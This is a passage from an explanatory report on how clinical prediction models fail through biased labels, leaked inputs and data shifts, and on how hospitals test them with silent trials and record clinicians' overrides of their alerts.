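| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
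| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the prediction of cost less accurate. The resulting share is still well below 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to a model in advance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

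Later work has used the same case to look for ways to prevent the fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three labels using a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. The method can compare only labels that a health system has already recorded, so somebody still has to think of a better one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of inputs, which matters because some inputs predict cost better than they predict need. For instance, Black patients in the original study had lower specialist costs than equally ill White patients, so past spending on specialists partly measures access to care.

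### Risk that depends on treatment

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

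Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The label therefore recorded who died after receiving that care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without it. A doctor who followed the model might have sent home the patients who most needed to be admitted.

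Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would predict their deaths more accurately than one that did not.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they could not read the networks to check for similar errors. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had the same fault but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

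Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from that project, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds up separate risk curves for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and users can inspect and redraw each curve. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above that of two less readable methods (0.846 and 0.849), and it reproduced the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. If so, removing asthma alone might not be enough, because lung disease and wheezing were also inputs and could carry part of the same pattern.

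### Inputs that reveal the clinician's suspicion

The pneumonia model also picked up doctors' judgement from the tests they ordered. Its risk estimate fell when nobody had measured the patient's blood urea nitrogen, probably because doctors seldom order this test for people who look well. Such inputs can improve a prediction of death, but they can make a model meant to warn clinicians useless, because the clinician already suspects the problem. Researchers call this label leakage.

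Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, is a prominent example of a model trained on skewed data. According to University of Michigan IHPI, the model's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians recognised sepsis, which may be hours after it began, and could not learn from cases they missed. The model's inputs may have made this worse. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of them reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. An antibiotic order is a likely example, since it usually enters the record only after somebody suspects an infection.

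In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Wiens's team tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made before that point. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and evaluated the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
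|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance when its predictions could have told clinicians something new. The PPV of 5% at that stage was about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert carried no information. The middle row, which resembles the usual way of testing such models, looks better partly because in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered one of these treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria.

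Epic replied that other organisations had found that the same model benefited patients. That is possible even if the model's predictions only reflect a clinician's existing suspicion, because an alert might still speed up treatment that someone was already considering.

Version 2 did much better on a similar test. Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they kept only predictions from before the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In the Michigan data, lactate was the first of the orders in 47% of cases, so it is often the earliest sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. Version 2's accuracy may therefore still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions,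 though far less than version 1's did.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3 rather than billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a better label, but it is one of several definitions in use. When Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same scores, the results differed greatly. The PPV and warning time in the table are for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity under each definition.

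| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A supplier could advertise the highest AUROC by choosing SEP-1 or the highest PPV by choosing Sepsis-3. The definitions also classify some patients differently. Among 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, 374 met Sepsis-3 but only six met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

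None of the sepsis definitions necessarily marks the moment when treatment should start. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports on 153 clinicians at three medical centres who reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that predicted that onset three hours ahead could therefore still be four hours later than the average time at which these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

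Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, also counts only patients for whom staff ordered cultures or antibiotics. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group of patients, the overlooked cases are labelled as not having sepsis in both the training data and the test data, so the model would appear accurate for that group.

### Language models

Language models could bring back the fault in version 1. Dutta and colleagues describe newer sepsis models that use language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes. They expect this to improve performance, because notes contain information that the structured record lacks, such as a suspicion of infection. But a sepsis alert based on a doctor's written suspicion gives that doctor little new information. A hospital would have to test such a model on predictions made before anyone wrote the suspicion down to find out whether it gives real warning.

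Errors in language models that suggest diagnoses are harder to trace to their source because these models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from one chosen label. Trials that report average scores are unlikely to reveal errors that affect one group. Of the nine main studies in the October 2026 review by Sánchez, two tested physicians with language models, and each used six written cases. A group that makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients might not appear in any of six cases. Only one of the nine studies audited fairness between groups.

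### What clinicians do with a biased model

A clinician who examines the patient might still notice that a biased model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

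Participants first assessed two patients without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

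| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced this harm by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval allows for a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have brought clinicians back to their accuracy without AI. This matters because regulators had recommended explanations as a way to limit the damage from a model's errors.

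One possible reason is that an image explanation concerns a single prediction. It can highlight part of an X-ray, but it does not show that the model makes the same mistake for many similar patients. Image explanations may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

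The figures from Jabbour and colleagues also show how a model can improve clinicians' average accuracy while harming a minority of patients. Suppose a model is biased for 10% of patients and behaves like the standard model for the rest, and clinicians respond as they did to the predictions without explanations. Their accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points overall but fall by 11.3 points for the affected patients. The overall gain would disappear only if the bias affected more than about a fifth of patients.

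These were written cases, but doctors who used the cost-based score with real patients did not correct many of its errors either. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the greatest predicted illness at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. Doctors had information from patients' records and claims, but their decisions still closely followed the score's racial pattern. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not solely responsible.

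### Errors that appear only in the totals

A doctor judges one patient at a time, and a biased output can look reasonable for each one. A hypothetical hospital treats 1,000 patients with a serious condition each year, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Patients the model detects | 810 | 60 | 870 |
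| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The overall sensitivity of 87% is close to the figure for group A, although the model misses four in ten patients in group B. An update could raise overall sensitivity while making the model worse for group B. For example, if sensitivity rose to 92% in group A and fell to 50% in group B, the overall figure would rise to 87.8%.

Suppose 50 doctors share these patients equally, so each sees 18 from group A and two from group B in a year. With the original model, a doctor has a 36% chance of seeing no misses in group B and a 48% chance of seeing exactly one. Even if the model were equally good for both groups, 18% of doctors would see exactly one miss in group B, so a single miss is weak evidence that the model is worse for that group. The average doctor would also see 1.8 misses in group A and 0.8 in group B, and might conclude that the model mainly fails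 patients in group A.

The pooled records clearly show that the model's sensitivity in group B is below 90%. It missed 40 of 100 patients, when a sensitivity of 90% would have produced about ten misses. A doctor working alone would need ten years to see even 20 patients from group B, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the model.

This assumes that doctors learn about every miss, which they often do not. It also assumes that the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to, but at Mass General Brigham, race was unknown for 13.9% of encounters. Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare. An audit by race and sex would not have found the error in the pneumonia models, because the patients at risk were people with asthma.

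## How a shadow trial tests a model without affecting care

Pooled records can reveal errors that no single doctor would notice, and a hospital is better off collecting these records before anyone acts on the model's output. A shadow trial allows this by running the model but hiding its output from the staff who treat the patients. The Tufts figures for Epic's sepsis model came from a trial of this kind.

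### The steps in order

The hospital first fixes the model version and the threshold. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the results will mix data from two versions. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing early results, the new threshold will look better on those patients than on later ones. A team that wants to use the trial to choose a threshold therefore needs to test it on a second group of patients.

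Next, the team connects the model to live data, with the same feeds, formats and timing as in routine use. At Amsterdam UMC, a program runs each morning for every cardiology outpatient with an appointment that day, according to *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*. It estimates each patient's probability of dying or having an unplanned hospital admission within two years, and lists the five inputs that most influenced the estimate.

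The team then has to keep the model's output from the treating staff. This is easy if a separate research group holds the scores in its own database. It is harder if the scores are stored in the medical record, as they are in Amsterdam, or if some of the researchers also treat the patients. A log of who opened each score would reveal most leaks.

The system stores every score with the time the model produced it, as well as the inputs and any failures. The time matters because hospital databases often file a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00, a doctor orders antibiotics at 8:45 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:10. In a test on old data, an alert based on that result can seem to come 45 minutes before the doctor's order, but in live use it would come 25 minutes after.

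Reviewers who don't know the model's scores then establish what was wrong with each patient. If they checked only the patients the model flagged, they would find almost none of the cases it missed and would overestimate its sensitivity. If they can't review everyone, they need at least a random sample of the unflagged patients.

For some conditions, the medical record contains no usable outcome to check a model's predictions against. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial protocol for one such case, a model that estimates the risk of deterioration in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit. Children deteriorate for many reasons, but the model had learned only from cardiac arrests. The protocol therefore recruits medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for the patients' care while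 they take part. A trainee scans a code at the bedside and records their own estimate of the child's risk before seeing the model's risk trend. The trainee then corrects the model's latest value if it seems wrong and writes down the reason. The plan was to run the trial for six months with up to 1,200 patients. Trainees can be wrong too, so the trial measures their agreement with the model more than the model's accuracy, but their notes can show which complications the model tends to miss.

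The team also compares results between groups of patients, which it should choose before the trial starts. The intensive care protocol uses age and first language. Comparing wards or types of scanner can be just as useful, because a data fault may affect only one of them.

Finally, the hospital applies pass and fail limits that it wrote down in advance. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside predefined limits. Without such limits, a team that has spent two years on a model can easily explain away a poor result. The limits should cover the number of alerts as well as accuracy, because a sensitive model can produce more alerts than a ward can handle.

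### How many patients a trial needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition, however many others the trial includes. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of d on either side, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of true cases:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.60 to within 0.05, a sepsis trial needs about 369 patients with sepsis (3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025). If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, as at Tufts, the trial must include about 11,200 encounters.

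| Margin around a sensitivity of 0.60 | Patients with sepsis | Encounters at 3.3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 93 | about 2,800 |
| ±0.05 | 369 | about 11,200 |
| ±0.03 | 1,025 | about 31,100 |

Specificity takes far less time to measure than sensitivity. About 10,800 of the 11,200 encounters would not involve sepsis. That is enough to estimate a specificity of 87.6% to within 0.6 percentage points. A hospital can therefore learn how many false alerts to expect long before it knows how many cases the model misses.

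Comparing groups requires many more patients. If a tenth of the 369 sepsis cases came from one group, the margin of error for the model's sensitivity in that group would be about 16 percentage points either way. Estimating that sensitivity to within 5 points would take about 112,000 encounters. The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, but repeat visits by the same patient add less information than visits by new patients.

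Because of chance, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.60 would fail a requirement of "at least 0.60" about half the time. A more cautious hospital could require the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.60, which would take an observed sensitivity of about 0.65 with 369 cases.

After recruiting patients, a shadow trial must also wait for their outcomes. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, but the Amsterdam model predicts events over two years, so the full results for a patient seen today will arrive in two years.

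### What live data reveal

The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that testing a model on old records from a second hospital, a common check that researchers consider demanding, can't show whether the model's inputs are available at the point of care. Old records are more complete than live ones because staff have had time to enter late results and correct mistakes.

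Live data can also arrive late, out of order or not at all. Tonekaboni and colleagues timed their own system, which takes signals from bedside monitors and prepares them for the model. The median delay was 4.6 seconds, but a tenth of the data took more than 64 seconds. A one-minute delay hardly matters for a risk trend that develops over hours, but it would matter for a cardiac arrest alarm.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and Li, 2021) examines why a model that predicts infections caught in hospital performed worse in live use than on past records. The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on records from 2019–2020 and did slightly worse when it ran live in 2020–2021. The paper divides this gap into temporal shift, meaning changes in patients and clinical practice, and infrastructure shift, meaning changes in how the system obtains and processes the data. Most of the gap came from infrastructure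 shift, even though the model ran live during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients and practice were changing quickly.

A hospital can separate the two causes by scoring the same patients twice, first from the live feed and later from its research database. Because the patients are the same, any difference between the scores must come from how the data reached the model.

Changes over time can still make a model less accurate. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a silent test of 5,882 appointments over 13 months. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training data to 5% during the test. The model's most predictive input was the recorded reason for the appointment. Staff had left the reason as "None Given" for about 13–15% of appointments in the early training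 years, but for only 5–6% by the time the hospital began to act on the predictions. The input could have lost some of its meaning through this change in record-keeping, even if the patients had stayed the same.

The team can also use the stored scores to count how many alerts the model would have sent to each ward at each hour of the day. They can test other thresholds, or rules for muting repeat alerts, without interrupting nurses.

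### The Toronto kidney trial

Hydronephrosis is kidney swelling that occurs when urine does not drain properly. In many babies it resolves without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell the two groups apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every few months for several years. Some babies also have a scan with a radioactive tracer, which can require a needle in a vein and a catheter in the bladder. A model that could identify the obstructed kidneys from ultrasound images might spare many babies these tests.

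*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The developers had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of that dataset. They set the threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity, because missing an obstruction is worse than raising a false alarm.

From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on their scans. The AUROC fell to 0.50, with a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave almost every kidney the same score. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

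The researchers considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, with a mean age of 35 weeks compared with 61 in the training data. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The new images also looked different, although the team had cropped and standardised them the same way as the old ones.

| Model | Scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
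| Original | Random fifth of old data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent dataset | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side of the body as inputs | First silent dataset | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with age blanked out | First silent dataset | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with side blanked out | First silent dataset | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Images saved as JPEG, with age and side | First silent dataset | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
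| Images saved as JPEG, images only | First silent dataset | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent dataset | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent dataset | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep all of it. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The original test could not have exposed the fault because its images, a random fifth of the old scans, were also JPEGs.

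That repair restored the model's ability to rank kidneys by their likelihood of obstruction, but its threshold still flagged about 70% of the unobstructed kidneys (specificity was 26–32%). The team had used these scans to find the fault, so they could no longer test the solution fairly. Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old data and the first silent dataset together, then tested it on 711 new scans, including 75 of obstructed kidneys. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 with age and kidney side included and 0.92 without them.

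On those 711 scans, the image-only model would have flagged about 380 kidneys, of which roughly one in five were obstructed. It would have left about 330 unflagged, only one of which was obstructed. The low PPV would be a serious weakness if the model were used to select babies for surgery, but the unflagged group matters more for deciding which babies can safely skip an invasive test.

Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys, which they took as support for the model's safety. But only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys belonged to girls, and only one to a child with swelling on both sides. Detecting all six of the girls' obstructed kidneys is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the researchers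 counted repeat scans of one child as separate cases.

The labels are also imperfect. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction, and the decision to operate partly reflects the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. None of this weakens the main result, since no plausible labelling error would make a good model flag every kidney.

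### More recent trials

The fall in performance is usually smaller than in Toronto, and it can be easy to play down. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay for more than three days. It was right for 88% of patients in the test data. During a six-month silent trial in 2024, it was right for 77.6% of 1,052 admissions. The researchers describe the two results as consistent, but the error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to 22.4%.

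In the test data, 73% of stays were long, so predicting a long stay for every child would have been right 73% of the time. The published accuracy for short and long stays implies that only about 63% of stays were long in the silent period. This change alone would have lowered accuracy by about one point, so most of the ten-point fall has another cause.

One possibility is that the model had less information when it ran live. The researchers trained it on everything recorded during a child's first day. They also assigned the initial diagnosis codes to that day because they assumed children arrive with a diagnosis from the referring hospital. In the silent deployment, however, the model made its prediction on admission. If some codes or results came later, it would have lacked inputs that were always present in training. A log of missing inputs could confirm or rule this out.

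Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used a shadow trial to set up AI software for chest X-rays before putting it into use. The software can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and each site has to choose which of them should move an X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month silent run of the software on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors.

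About 1% of such X-rays show a detectable lung cancer, so the researchers could expect only about 138 cancers, many of them still undiagnosed when the trial ended. They therefore measured sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer and used the data from the silent trial to estimate the workload.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Sensitivity | X-rays prioritised | Estimated PPV |
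|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 2.6% |

A group of clinicians chose 32. The share of X-rays prioritised was counted directly and is the most reliable figure in the table. The PPV depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of patients have cancer. For the chosen set, it would be about 2% if half as many patients had cancer and about 9% if twice as many did.

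The sensitivity figures cover only cancers where the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so they don't show whether the software can find cancers that radiologists miss. This limitation is acceptable for ordering a queue when a radiologist will read every X-ray anyway. But the group chose the abnormalities using the same X-rays later used to measure performance, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The research team also included staff of the software's manufacturer.

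Language models can lose accuracy in live use too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads clinical notes to detect six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. The team scored it with F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1. On 263 old notes, F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. On 884 new notes over three silent months in 2025, it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

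The two measurements differ because the silent figures pool three judgements about each side effect: how severe it was, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. Pooling is unlikely to explain the fall, though, because on the old notes the system had scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each of the three for current side effects. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the patients and in how clinicians write their notes. The silent phase could not show whether the system helped anyone, so they then tested it with research staff in a separate randomised study.

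### What published trials measure

These trials are more thorough than most. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. Far fewer checked the model's output against an outcome established in the clinic, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The studies gave relatively little attention to the people who would use the model. The name and stated purpose of a silent trial also differed between papers.

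El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reached a similar view from a broader search. They found only 18 empirical studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, and describe the concept of silent evaluation as unsettled.

Published trials may also overstate how often models pass. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden, who previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial there an "algorithm graveyard" in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. Developers have little reason to write a paper about a model they abandoned, and the Toronto kidney model might have gone unreported if nobody had repaired it.

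McCradden leads CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials), an international group that is trying to agree on standards. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals could get more from the silent phase, for example by using it to test local fairness, choose risk thresholds and involve patients. The group prefers the term "translational trial", which would also cover how staff work, what the system costs and what the law requires. It plans to survey current practice and then develop guidance by international consensus.

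The review by Tikhomirov and colleagues is part of that work. No formal guidelines existed when it appeared in *Nature Health* in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden said at the time that silent trials should eventually become mandatory. A mandate would achieve little until someone specifies what a trial must measure, because a hospital could comply by reporting an AUROC without checking patients' outcomes.

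Much of this literature comes from one circle of researchers. McCradden is an author on the Toronto kidney trial, the intensive care protocol and the 2026 review, and several Toronto colleagues belong to CANAIRI. The results from Great Ormond Street, Manchester and Boston are useful partly because they come from other groups.

### What hidden output cannot show

A shadow trial tests only the model. Measuring over-reliance, under-reliance or alert fatigue requires tests in which clinicians see the output.

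The intensive care protocol is a partial exception. Each trainee estimates the child's risk before and after seeing the model's trend, so the difference measures how much the trend changes their estimate. But the trainees know their answers won't affect treatment, and they have time set aside to give them. A nurse who sees the trend while caring for five other patients may respond quite differently.

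Usual care also affects the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that some apparent false alarms may be real emergencies that clinicians noticed and prevented. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who would all deteriorate without prompt treatment. Staff recognise 70 of them unaided and treat them in time, and the other 30 deteriorate. The measured PPV would be 30%, although all 100 warnings were right. The 30% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often staff would learn something new from an alert. To distinguish false alarms from prevented emergencies, reviewers have to look at each patient's treatment as well as the outcome.

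A shadow trial does not correct a badly chosen label, so it would not have caught the asthma error in the pneumonia models. It would also have missed the bias in the cost-based score if the hospital had checked the score against later costs.

The results apply only to the conditions of the trial. Once clinicians can see the scores, they treat some patients earlier and prevent some of the predicted events. Liley (2024) calls this performative prediction and warns that a model retrained on such data may underestimate the risk of the patients it helped. Records from a shadow trial are free of this effect, so they are worth keeping after the model goes live.

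### Withholding a warning that may be right

During a shadow trial, some hidden alerts will be correct. In the sepsis trial of 11,200 encounters, a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 would flag about 220 patients with sepsis, and their clinicians would not see the alerts. They would already be treating some of these patients for sepsis, but probably not all.

The usual defence of shadow trials is that these patients receive the same care they would have if the hospital had never obtained the model, and that nobody yet knows whether its alerts do more good than harm. At the specificity measured at Tufts, the same trial would also hide about 1,340 false alerts. The first Toronto model would have labelled every baby's kidney as obstructed, and acting on it could have exposed babies to unnecessary catheters and radioactive tracers.

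This defence of hiding a model's output weakens as evidence accumulates. Once the model has met the limits written in advance, the hospital needs another reason to keep hiding its output. These limits therefore protect patients by stopping a hospital from introducing a poor model and by giving it a point at which to stop withholding a good one.

A hidden output is harder to handle when it points to a serious condition that can still be treated weeks later. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of their apparent false positives may have been undiagnosed cancers. They had anonymised the data before analysis, which protected privacy but prevented the analysts from contacting patients. A hospital could instead ask an independent radiologist to review X-rays where the software marked a mass that the original report did not mention, and recall the patient if the radiologist agreed with the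 software. The trial would then affect care for a few patients, and the analysis would have to count them separately. This would not work for sepsis, because a review the following week would be too late and an immediate one would amount to showing the alert.

One way to retrain a model safely after launch is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the model produces no scores, so that it doesn't affect their outcomes. Liley examines the ethics of this practice. It is harder to defend than a shadow trial because the hospital would deny some patients a tool it already considers good enough to use on everyone else.

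Shadow trials usually run without individual consent. The ethics board for the intensive care protocol waived it because the trial changed no one's care and the unit lacked the staff to ask every family. Great Ormond Street's ethical approval covered anonymised routine data and did not require consent, and the Manchester trusts treated their trial as a service evaluation that required no formal ethical approval. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for expedited ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the board must also decide whether the software is a medical device, which would bring further requirements.

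MGH AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* objects that patients can become unwitting participants in AI research, and argues that hospitals should at least tell them when a trial may affect clinical decisions. This would apply to a trial in which scores leak to treating doctors or reviewers call patients back, but not to a strictly silent one. A notice in the clinic naming the model, the data it uses and the trial's end date would inform patients without requiring each of them to sign a form.

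There is little evidence on what patients want. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 patients and families after clinic visits, and 68% supported using AI in their care. Those who did not support it worried that AI would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire was unvalidated and was about AI that doctors would use openly, so the results are weak evidence of how families feel about a hospital testing a model on their child's scans without telling them.

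## How overrides work and what their records reveal

A shadow trial ends when clinicians start to see the model's output. From then on, the hospital can record how they respond and use the records to measure how much they rely on the model. The value of the records depends on how the software lets clinicians disagree and what it stores when they do.

### Five ways to override a model

| Form of override | Cost to the clinician | What the record usually contains |
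|---|---|---|
| Ignoring passive advice | Almost none | Nothing, unless the software logs who opened the advice |
| Dismissing an alert | An interruption and a click | The user and the time |
| Giving a required reason | An interruption, a choice from a list and sometimes typing | A reason, which may not be the real one |
| Getting a second approval | Waiting, plus a colleague's time | Two names and two decisions |
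| Switching the system off | Little effort, but correct alerts disappear too | A gap |

Passive advice doesn't block the clinician's work. In the Kenyan clinics covered by *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the language model gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, which happened in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%). By the last month, use ranged from 41% at one clinic to 81% at another. Many clinicians were therefore bypassing the model before it produced any output.

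An alert that requires a reason for overriding it takes more effort to dismiss. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of such an alert in 15 US primary care clinics. The alert recommended a drug, a blood test and, optionally, a kidney specialist's advice for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. To continue, the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or choose a reason for overriding it.

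Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and deferred 182 (14.6%). Deferring required no explanation, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors used it as a workaround. The timing annoyed doctors, one of whom objected that the alert came before they had met the patient.

If overriding a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, some clinicians may accept it by mistake. One alert had the recommended orders already ticked, and in four cases a doctor seems to have prescribed a drug unintentionally. One patient found losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

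Requiring staff to give a reason for an override doesn't guarantee a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for 43.3%, which only confirms that an override took place. They typed their own reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single repeated letter.

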